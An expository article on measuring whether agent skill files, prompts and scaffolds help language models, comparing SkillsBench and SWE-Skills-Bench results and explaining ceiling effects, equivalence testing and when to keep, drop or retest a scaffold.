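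These are the latest versions of both studies:

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | 8 domains | software engineering |
| Tasks | 87, written by people | 980, written by a language model |
| Skills | chosen for high quality | 98 public skills |
| Loading | the agent decides | forced |
| Score for a task | pass only if every check passes | share of checks passed |
| Runs per task in each condition | 3 in each of 18 configurations | 1 in each of 4 configurations |
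| Average without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Average with skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

In the first version of SkillsBench, with 84 tasks and seven configurations, Li and colleagues found an average lift of 16.2 points, ranging from 4.5 in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. The two averages are close, but the versions are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that 79 of the current 87 tasks were also in an earlier set of 86, and that some of these shared tasks now have different instructions, skills or environments.

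The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, but on SWE-Skills-Bench it lost 0.3 points in Codex and gained 0.6 in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.5 points on SkillsBench and 0.8 on SWE-Skills-Bench.

### How much of the gap is a ceiling

SWE-Skills-Bench had a baseline of 76.6%, much higher than that of SkillsBench, which left less room for a gain. In SkillsBench, skills prevented about 25% of failures. Preventing the same share in SWE-Skills-Bench would give a lift of 5.9 points, so by this measure the smaller headroom accounts for about 10.7 points of the 16.3-point gap between the two studies' lifts. Skills in SkillsBench also roughly doubled the odds of success. Doubling the odds from a 76.6% success rate would give a lift of about 10 points, so by that measure headroom accounts for only about 6.5 points.

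The individual pairs of runs also show that the ceiling is only part of the explanation. In 1,313 of the 3,920 pairs, both runs passed every check, so the skill had nothing to improve. Excluding these pairs raises the average lift from 0.34 to only 0.51 points, although the remaining pairs had about 35 points of headroom. In another 1,398 pairs, the agent passed the same incomplete set of checks with and without the skill.

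Faulty tests may also make some of the remaining headroom unattainable. A language model wrote the tests, and Han and colleagues list a human audit as future work. SkillsBench guards against such faults by requiring a reference solution that passes every check.

The scoring rules also exaggerate the gap between the two baselines. SkillsBench counts a task as failed if any check fails. Under that rule, the bare agents in SWE-Skills-Bench would have failed at least the 1,398 tasks that neither run completed, so their baseline would have been at most 64%.

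### Software engineering and other domains

In the latest version of SkillsBench, skill files raised scores most in natural science (28.8 points), compared with 11.6 points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skill files add less in programming and mathematics because models learn more about these subjects in training.

How much of the gap this explains is unclear, because the first and latest versions of SkillsBench give different estimates. In the first version, skills prevented 7% of software-engineering failures, which would give a lift of 1.6 points at the SWE-Skills-Bench baseline. If that figure is the better guide, headroom and domain together explain nearly all of the gap. In the latest version, skills prevented 19%, which would give a lift of 4.4 points and leave about 4 points of the gap unexplained, but that figure comes from only 16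 tasks.

### Good skills on tasks that need them

Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Reviewers also ran agents on each proposed task with and without the skills, and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. Eighty-seven of the 400 submissions remained. The 16.6 points are therefore the gain from good skills on tasks where skills make a difference, which Li and colleagues call an optimistic scenario. Han and colleagues chose skills by topic and practicality, without requiring that they help.

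In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues criticise SkillsBench more strongly, arguing that its skills fit the tasks so closely that they almost give the solution. One task asks the agent to find which days rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The three skills for this task explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days.

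SkillsBench has safeguards against this. Authors must write skills independently of the benchmark, and an automatic check rejects skills that contain a task's filenames, expected outputs or exact solution commands. But a skill can pass that check and still cover every difficult step. Gains this large also strongly affect the average. The ten tasks that benefited most gained 67 points on average and account for 7.7 points of the overall 16.6-point gain.

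Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested how much the choice of skills matters when the tasks stay the same. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and replaced it with public skills from a library of 37,596. A text search produced 50 candidates per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked them by relevance. These are the pass rates with the original skill and with the top-ranked replacement:

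| Configuration | No skill | SkillsBench's skill | Top-ranked public skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

On average, the original skills added 10.1 points and ordinary public skills added 4.8, about half as much, even though reviewers had selected the tasks because skills help with them.

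A skill can cover the right subject but omit the hard part of the task. One task was to clean up laboratory results recorded in mixed units. The top-ranked skill converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew which unit each value was in, which was part of what it had to work out. Cheng and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates again by how many of the task's required operations each one supported. Pass rates with the new top-ranked skills were 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points higher. However, each pass rate comes from 69 runs, so the gain is only three or four extra passes per configuration.

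### Skills that agents write for themselves

Skills that agents wrote themselves did not help in either version of SkillsBench. In the first, the agent wrote useful procedures before solving the task, and the average pass rate fell by 1.3 points. In the latest version, one session wrote the skill files and a fresh session used them to solve the task. Pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

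Some of the skills contained mistakes presented as fact. One gave the units of a 3D model's coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without checking and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The skill written by people included a warning against assuming the units were millimetres.

But bad advice can't explain the whole fall in scores. Li and colleagues also found that the agent never opened the self-written files in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined. An unopened file should not lower the score, so something else in the set-up may have contributed. It is hard to say how much that contributed, because the 12 runs were not a random sample.

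### Forced loading and statistical power

Forced loading is unlikely to explain why SWE-Skills-Bench found so little benefit. When Liu and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.6 load well-matched skills, it scored 4.2 points higher than when it could choose whether to load them. But forced loading also prevents an agent from ignoring a poorly matched skill, which may have made some of the losses in SWE-Skills-Bench larger than they would be in ordinary use.

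Low statistical power partly explains another prominent result, that 92 of the 98 skills had no significant effect. Han and colleagues tested each skill on ten tasks, and a sign-flip test on so few tasks can easily miss a real effect. But the average over all 3,920 pairs is much more precise. Only 240 pairs differed by at least half of the checks. Even if all of those had differed by 100 points and every other changed pair by 50, the standard error of the average would be about 0.6 points, assuming independent pairs. The true average lift on such tasks is therefore unlikely to be above about 1.5 points.

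The six significant results, four gains and two losses, also need caution because 98 tests at the 0.05 level could produce about five by chance. Holm's correction would require a *p*-value of about 0.0005 for the strongest result, but the smallest possible with ten tasks is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, so no skill could have passed, however well it worked. Effects that recur across configurations, and logs that show how they arose, are stronger evidence.

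### Three skills and what they changed

The viper-configuration skill, for the settings library Viper, raised the average score on its tasks by 17.7 points, from 59.6% to 77.3%. Scores rose in all four configurations, by 10.3 to 22.0 points. In one task, the program had to read settings from several sources, some of which took priority over others. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own loader and passed 27% of the checks, while with the skill it used Viper and passed 93%. The agents' own tests of such loaders often missed the faults that the study's checks found.

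The asyncio-patterns skill, which covers running several operations at once in Python, lowered the average by 17.0 points, from 83.2% to 66.2%. The loss was between 16 and 19 points in every configuration, so a chance result in one of them can't explain it. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to broad guidance that fits the tasks poorly.

They trace the cause more precisely for another skill, github-actions-templates. A task asked for four files in a folder called ci. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent used the location in the skill's template instead, and 14 checks failed because the files were not in ci. Missing or misplaced files accounted for 39 of the 118 cases in which a skill lowered a score by 50 points or more. Such losses can understate the quality of the work, which may only need a file moved, but the agent has still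 made a mistake by ignoring an explicit instruction.

The third skill, vitest-unit-testing, helped one agent a lot and another very little. Its tasks use the testing tool Vitest, which is not installed at the start. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the necessary tools in four of the ten tasks and submitted code in the other six without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests every time, and its average score rose by 41.3 points.

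The other three configurations already installed the tools in nine or ten of the tasks. For them, the skill changed the score by +0.6, +8.0 and −9.5 points, none of which was significant. An evaluator who tested the skill only with GPT-5.4-mini would greatly overestimate its value to the other configurations. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's gain came from installing and using a tool, so one sentence in the prompt might have achieved much the same.

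### The same skills in nine configurations

Han and colleagues conclude more generally that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. With Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. But each task had only one run per condition. Even if no skill had any effect, about half of those whose scores changed in both harnesses would appear to help in one and hurt in the other by chance. The Vitest logs are better evidence for the conclusion than this count.

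Cheng and colleagues tested the full set of 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses, running each task three times per condition. Unlike in SkillsBench itself, the prompt told the agent to use the skills. Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine configurations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
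| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained more points from the skills than the weaker Qwen model in every harness. A model can be too weak to carry out a skill's instructions, so a low baseline does not guarantee a large gain. But the skills multiplied Qwen's odds of success by more than GPT-5.5's in both Codex and OpenClaw, so which model gained more in those two harnesses again depends on the scale.

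On 32 of the 87 tasks, the skills helped in at least one configuration and hurt in another. This is weak evidence that the skills' effect really differs between configurations. If a skill did nothing and every configuration passed a task half the time, then with three runs per condition there would still be about a 95% chance that at least one of the nine configurations showed a gain and another a loss.

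One task asks the agent to schedule exams by any method, but its skills recommend integer programming, an exact optimisation technique. According to the logs, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, at least once with a simpler search method. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one of these runs, it set up the problem wrongly, corrected the mistake and spent the rest of its time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 also had trouble with the recommended method in one run, but switched to a simpler one and passed.

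### Finding skills in a large library

In both large studies, the agent received skills that someone had already matched to the task. According to *SkillBuffBench*, almost all the evidence on skills comes from such settings, whereas real agents choose from whatever is installed. Liu and colleagues had agents search a library of 34,198 skills and pick five. These are the pass rates on SkillsBench, with and without its own skills in the library:

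| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Search, SkillsBench's skills in the library | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search, only other public skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |

When the models could find only other public skills, the gain for Opus shrank to 3.0 points, and Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. Opus loaded skills in only 16% of runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills.

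They also tested Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 command-line tasks that was not designed around skills. Opus scored 57.7% without skills and 61.4% with skills it found by search, a gain of about three tasks. It reached 65.5% only after an extra step in which it read the task, attempted a solution, judged the result and rewrote the skills for that task.

The extra step gives the agent a practice attempt that the baseline lacks, so the full gain of 7.8 points is not the effect of finding skills in a library. A fairer baseline would let the agent make that attempt and write its own notes without any skills from the library. When the library held only other public skills, the step didn't help Opus on SkillsBench, and its score went from 38.4% to 37.9%.

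Loading the full skill library is no solution either. Wizwand's *Agent Task Completion on SkillsBench*, a table comparing ways of selecting skills, lists a pass rate of 3.2% with the full library loaded, 5.2% with no skill and 22.6% with the best selection method. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the table gives only pass rates.

Agents can also benefit less when they are given more skills, even if all of them are relevant. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. Cheng and colleagues found that it helped to tell the agent what each stage of the work should produce, or which files each skill needs from another. The second kind of instruction did best on tasks with five or six skills, adding a further 3 to 12 points, but there were only 11 such tasks and the gain was one to four runs out of 33.

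### When the model already does what the prompt asks

Studies of prompts disagree for some of the same reasons. The best-known technique is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an early meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found strong gains mainly in mathematics and logic. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Several ways of asking for reasoning gave similar small gains, which vanished on models that already reason before answering.

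That result can occur without a ceiling, since a model that gets many questions wrong can still gain nothing from an instruction to reason if it already reasons without one. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the further possibility that a prescribed reasoning format interferes with the model's own way of reasoning.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much spontaneous reasoning affects the baseline by comparing chain-of-thought answers with two kinds of direct answer. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens (a few words), which left no room to reason.

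Many models reasoned even when asked not to. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the mathematics tests, gave long answers to 79% of 398 competition problems, although its reasoning mode was off and the prompt asked for no working. Chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points over this baseline and 16.0 points over one that forced the model to answer without working. If the long answers already contain the benefit of reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting can help only on the other 21% of problems. The expected gain is then 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

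The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, about one in five pairs of models changed order. On a suite of school mathematics, models with higher baseline scores gained less from chain-of-thought when measured against the requested baseline, but more when measured against the forced one. Of 20 published comparisons the team examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers, so those comparisons may have understated the effect of written reasoning by very different amounts.

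Five-shot prompting, another common technique, shows the model five solved examples first. When the examples contained only answers, it lowered accuracy in school mathematics by 5.7 points on the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 on the forced one. The examples led the models to answer briefly, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. They may have helped in themselves, but they also removed reasoning the models would otherwise have done.

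The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt should compare it with the prompt they would otherwise use, which gives a difference of 2.7 points for Qwen4-Max. The forced baseline shows how much the written reasoning contributes, which matters to someone who wants to save time and money by suppressing it. Similarly, for the Vitest skill, installing the tools may be essential for every agent, but telling an agent to install them helps only if it wouldn't otherwise install them.

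Prompts that supply new information may stay useful for longer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-4o's code only slightly or made it worse, while contrastive explanations, which gave the model new information, still helped a little. Qwen2.5 continued to gain a lot from worked examples. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model it is an expert, which adds no information about the task, did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions.

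Evaluators can no longer get a clean baseline by switching reasoning off, because the flagship models of three leading developers don't allow it. They can still count how often a model gives a long answer when asked for a short one, which is a sign of reasoning in the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that 50 questions were enough to estimate this share well in mathematics. The count did not help on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, because many correct answers there are long names, so an answer can be long without containing any reasoning.

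## Deciding whether to keep, drop or retest a scaffold

A test can end in one of four verdicts: the scaffold helps, it harms, any effect is smaller than a stated amount, or the evaluator can't tell from this suite. When the baseline is high, people often mistake "can't tell" for "no effect", because the measured lift is usually small and nonsignificant in both cases. To avoid this, the evaluator has to decide before any runs what size of effect is too small to matter.

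### The evidence each verdict needs

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, describe a procedure that suits this decision. The evaluator sets a margin, which is the smallest effect worth having, and compares it with two confidence intervals around the lift. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the rules are:

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Usual decision |
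|---|---|---|
| It helps | The whole 95% interval is above +1 | Keep it |
| It harms | The whole 95% interval is below −1 | Drop or repair it |
| Any effect is smaller than 1 point | The whole 90% interval is between −1 and +1 | Drop it, unless it improves another outcome |
| Can't tell from this suite | Anything else | Run more tasks or harder ones |

The third row is an equivalence test. It combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain of 1 point or more and one to rule out a loss that large. Checking that a 90% interval lies entirely between -1 and +1 points gives the same answer, because the interval leaves out 5% on each side. The first two rows need the wider 95% interval because a scaffold with a negligible effect could produce a false alarm in either direction.

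These rules are stricter than an ordinary significance test. The scaffold in the earlier example fixed 12 of 500 tasks and broke 2, a lift of 2.0 points with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5. This is good evidence of some gain, but not of a gain above 1 point, so the table's verdict is "can't tell". Isager and Fitzgerald recommend reporting the ordinary test as well. If the scaffold costs almost nothing, evidence of some gain may be reason enough to keep it.

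Published labels can make it hard to tell whether a scaffold should be dropped or retested. Han and colleagues label a skill "Ineffective" when they find no reliable effect across its ten tasks, but "Can't tell" would be a better label. The Vitest skill, for example, is labeled "Ineffective" overall, although it raised the average score across the four configurations by 10.1 points.

A scaffold with a lift of exactly zero may still change which tasks the model passes. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used public results to compare compressed models with their originals. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they passed different tasks.

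### Choosing the smallest effect worth having

If the costs are known, the evaluator can start from the break-even point, which is the scaffold's added cost per task divided by the cost of a failure. If a scaffold adds $0.10 per task and each failure takes $20 of staff time to fix, the scaffold breaks even when it raises the success rate by 0.5 percentage points. The evaluator might set the margin at 1 point to allow for maintenance, and can also choose a smaller margin for losses than for gains, for example if the failures that the scaffold causes would be harder to notice.

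Equivalence margins borrowed from other studies may be far too wide near the ceiling. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models at the ceiling are equivalent. It justifies this margin on the grounds that these models were 30 to 48 points away from the next group, so 5 points would hardly matter when choosing between models. But at a 95% baseline, a scaffold that prevented every failure would add only 5 points.

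*NOLLI* (2026) uses an equivalence margin of 10 points to compare models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. For four models, the scores differed by up to 4.8 points and the differences were significant in McNemar tests. The study calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". If a base model scored 95%, a scaffold that added 4.8 points would remove nearly all the failures.

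The evaluator must also set the margin in advance, since almost any result looks negligible if the margin is wide enough. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin stated beforehand.

### Two nonsignificant results with different verdicts

In these two invented tests, the margin is 1 point and the lift is the same:

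| Tasks | Fixed | Broken | Lift | McNemar *p* | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14 | 10 | +0.2 points | 0.54 | −0.2 to +0.6 | Any effect is smaller than 1 point |
| 500 | 5 | 4 | +0.2 points | 1.00 | −0.8 to +1.2 | Can't tell |

Neither result is significant. The test with 500 tasks is the weaker evidence that the scaffold does nothing, even though its *p*-value is higher, because a gain of more than 1 point is still plausible. Lakens (2017) warns that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect.

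To plan an equivalence test, the evaluator needs the expected share of discordant pairs, *D*, and the margin as a fraction, *m*. Singh gives the number of tasks for 80% power as 6.18 × *D*/*m*², assuming the true effect is zero. However, this formula gives only 60% power. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, and each has a 20% chance of failing. For 80% power, each can fail only 10% of the time, and the formula becomes

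*N* = 8.56 × *D*/*m*²

With a margin of 1 point, the evaluator needs about 1,030 tasks if 1.2% of them produce discordant pairs, and about 3,400 if 4% do. The evaluator needs even more if the scaffold has a real effect just inside the margin.

As Singh points out, the number of tasks required depends on how often the results with and without the scaffold differ, not on how difficult the tasks are. An equivalence test therefore needs the fewest tasks on a suite where results almost never change. If no results change at all, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the lift is known exactly. The rule of three is safer here. With 100 tasks and no changed results, the scaffold might still fix up to 3% of similar tasks, so ruling out a 1-point gain takes at least 300 tasks.

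### Why a tight interval on easy tasks may not carry over

A result that justifies dropping the scaffold for easy tasks is compatible with a large gain on harder ones. Suppose the bare model passes 98% of the 2,000 tasks in the first invented test, which leaves 2 points of headroom. At the top of the interval, a gain of 0.6 points, the scaffold would prevent 30% of the failures. If it prevented the same share on tasks where the bare model passes 70%, it would add 9 points. If it instead multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on both sets of tasks, it would add about 7 points on the harder set.

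A scaffold can add at most 0.5 points to a baseline of 99.5%, so an evaluator who requires a 1-point gain cannot reach the verdict "it helps", however many tasks they run. Ruling out a 1-point gain on that suite is therefore no evidence against the scaffold.

The scaffold may not help on the harder tasks either, since the model may fail them for reasons the scaffold doesn't address. The evaluator has to test this directly and, until then, should name the tasks and their baseline in the verdict, as in "any effect is smaller than 1 point on this set of forms, where the bare model completes 98% of the forms".

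### Wrongly dropping a useful scaffold

The most obvious risk of dropping a scaffold is losing help that matters only in rare, hard cases. Suppose 2% of a firm's jobs are hard, and a scaffold raises the pass rate on them from 50% to 80% without affecting the rest. The overall lift is 0.6 points, which an evaluator using a 1-point margin would judge negligible, given enough data. Over 10,000 jobs, the scaffold prevents 60 failures. If each failure costs $1,000 instead of the usual $20, dropping the scaffold costs the firm $60,000. When failures differ this much in cost, the evaluator should set a separate margin for the expensive ones.

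Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* (2026) considers a skill "no longer necessary" if the base model passes the author's tests without it. That rule is reasonable only if the tests include hard cases. A model that passes all 20 of an author's tests could still fail up to 14% of similar tasks.

Anthropic applies the rule mainly to skills that teach the model something it can't do reliably. Other skills record how a team wants its work done, for example by listing its criteria for reviewing a confidentiality agreement. The base model may be able to do every step and still lack the team's criteria, so the tests have to check whether the model follows them.

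The error can be more serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers and governments use to judge how much harm a model could help someone do. If evaluators conclude from a saturated suite that scaffolds make no difference, they may test only the bare model and so underestimate what a person with better tools could do with it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns more generally in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) that evaluators who don't try prompts, tools and agent scaffolds may significantly underestimate a model. The paper cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

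AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best scaffolds built by outside developers with a simple ReAct agent on SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is saturated, or developers haven't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. AISI also says its own results may be too low, partly because it doesn't always build custom scaffolds.

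Some evidence also suggests that a simple scaffold can be enough. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measured the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's default scaffolds, which include a basic ReAct loop. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of scaffold lowered its estimates, but a scaffold built for one kind of task could still improve results.

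A scaffold that helps a model work for longer might show no lift under the usual token limits. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber evaluations usually allow, and solved some tasks for the first time. The Decoder reports that in a wider AISI study of seven suites, larger token budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models benefited most.

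When a test is meant to measure what a model can do, evaluators who can't tell whether a scaffold helps have a reason to keep it. They can use their strongest set-up and report the result as a lower limit on the model's ability.

### Wrongly keeping a useless or harmful scaffold

If a useless scaffold adds $0.10 to the cost of each task, a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a month wastes $1,000 a month. The scaffold can also slow the agent down. In the stress test by Kevin and colleagues, the average run took 451 seconds with 20 visible skills and 258 seconds with one.

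A scaffold can also interfere with the user's instructions, as when an agent saved files in the location given in a skill's template instead of the one in the task. Kevin and colleagues read the logs of runs in which a skill made the result worse. In some, the agent found the skill but then gave a cut-off answer, skipped a check or made extra tool calls that didn't improve the result.

The main danger with a safety prompt is that developers will trust it too much. Suppose a model refuses 198 of 200 plainly harmful requests, and all 200 when the developer adds a safety prompt. Two fixes are too few to show that the prompt helps, and the perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% on similar requests. It is almost no evidence of how the model handles requests disguised to get past it. If the developer removes another safeguard because of this score, such as a filter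 on the model's answers, the prompt has made the product less safe.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that nearly every model passes the easy items in safety suites, so a prompt's effect on those items is a poor guide to whether it helps. An evaluator should test the prompt on requests that the model sometimes gets wrong without it. The evaluator should also test it on harmless requests that look harmful, to check whether it makes the model refuse more of them.

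### Retesting when the model changes

A verdict applies to one configuration, so a new model needs a new test:

1. Run the new model without the scaffold, several times, on the old tasks and on the current set of hard tasks.
2. Run it with the full scaffold, and then with one piece of the scaffold removed at a time.
3. Remove all the pieces that seemed unnecessary at once, and compare this smaller scaffold with the full one.
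4. Keep the tasks that the new model always passes as regression tests.
5. Add new hard tasks to replace them, including failures from real use.

Step 3 is necessary because two pieces may do the same job. If a scaffold has a checklist and a reviewer that catch the same mistakes, removing either one will make no difference, but removing both may let the mistakes through.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an engineer's attempts to simplify a harness for building applications. The harness divided the work into stages and had a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested the running application. With Claude Opus 4.5, it cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a working video game and the single agent did not. The engineer first cut many parts at once. Performance fell, and it was hard to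 tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one at a time.

With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed the stages, but without the planner the agent built applications with fewer features. The evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with parts at the edge of the model's ability. If the engineer had tested only easy applications, the evaluator would have looked useless. These are one engineer's judgments of a few applications, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how much each piece adds.

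Regression tests and hard tasks have different purposes, so it helps to keep them in separate suites, as one product team described by Anthropic does. An Anthropic course recommends running tests on a schedule and whenever someone changes a skill or the agent's standing instructions. Each failure in production also becomes a permanent regression test.

Reviewing skill files without running them doesn't show which ones still help, though it would take far fewer resources. For 62 skills, Kevin and colleagues compared the measured lift with two scores for the written file, one from fixed rules and one from a language model. Both correlations were close to zero (−0.02 and −0.03).

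A provider may also change the model without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a check that estimates the model's ability from 40 questions and compares the result with an earlier estimate. The questions need to be hard enough for the model to fail some of them, or a better model would get the same perfect score. A clear rise or fall in the estimate is a reason to run the full retest.

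### One skill from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm uses an agent to fill in 10,000 PDF forms a month and is considering giving it a skill file. The skill adds $0.10 to the cost of each form and a failure costs $20, so the firm sets a margin of 1 point. It also requires that the skill leak no personal data and add no more than 10% to the total running time.

The evaluator draws 400 past forms at random and runs the bare model on them five times. The model completes 372 every time, 24 sometimes and 4 never, for an average of 97%. The reference solutions pass on all four forms the model never completed, so the headroom is the full 3 points.

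In a paired comparison on these 400 forms, the scaffold fixed 9 that the base model got wrong and broke 5 that it got right, for a lift of 1 point. This is a third of the headroom, but the confidence interval is too wide to decide whether to keep or drop the scaffold. With discordant pairs on 3.5% of forms, an equivalence test would need about 3,000 forms.

The evaluator then reads the failed attempts. About half of them involve the 20 forms with unlabelled fields, of which the model completes roughly 70%. It completes about 98.4% of the others, which puts the two kinds of form about 3.3 logits apart in difficulty. The skill includes a script for identifying unlabelled fields, so the evaluator collects new samples of both kinds and runs each form once with the skill and once without:

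| Forms | Baseline | With the skill | Fixed | Broken | Lift and interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn at random | 97.0% | 98.0% | 9 | 5 | +1.0 (90%: −0.5 to +2.5) | Can't tell |
| 300 with unlabelled fields | 70.0% | 81.0% | 48 | 15 | +11.0 (95%: +6.0 to +16.0) | It helps |
| 2,000 others | 98.4% | 98.5% | 18 | 16 | +0.1 (90%: −0.4 to +0.6) | Any effect is smaller than 1 point |

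In the 2,300 new runs with the skill, the agent leaks no personal data, so the leak rate is probably below 0.13%. Total running time rises by 6%.

About 500 of the firm's monthly forms have unlabelled fields. On these, the skill should prevent about 55 failures, worth $1,100, with an interval of $600 to $1,600. Loading the skill for every form would cost $1,000 a month and might lose money, while loading it only for forms with unlabelled fields would cost $50.

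The firm therefore narrows the skill's description. Because this changes the scaffold, the evaluator runs both new samples again. The agent now loads the skill for 285 of the 300 forms with unlabelled fields and for 40 of the 2,000 other forms. At those rates, it would load the skill about 665 times a month, costing about $67. The lift on the 300 forms is still about 10 points, so the firm keeps the skill.

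Six months later, the firm switches to a new model, which completes 93% of the 300 forms without the skill and 94% with it. The skill fixes 10 forms and breaks 7, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the skill still helps on these forms. At about $67 a month, it is cheap enough to keep for now. The evaluator moves the forms that the new model always completes into the regression suite and collects 300 harder forms, all scans with handwritten corrections.

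The new model completes 68% of the scanned forms without the skill and 80% with it. Removing the script lowers the score to 69%, so nearly all of the gain depends on the script. Removing the skill's written instructions leaves the score at 80%, because the model completes 10 forms it had failed and fails 10 it had completed. The 90% interval for the instructions' effect is about 2.5 points on either side of zero, too wide to show that they add less than a point. The firm keeps the script and will test the instructions again when it has more scanned forms.
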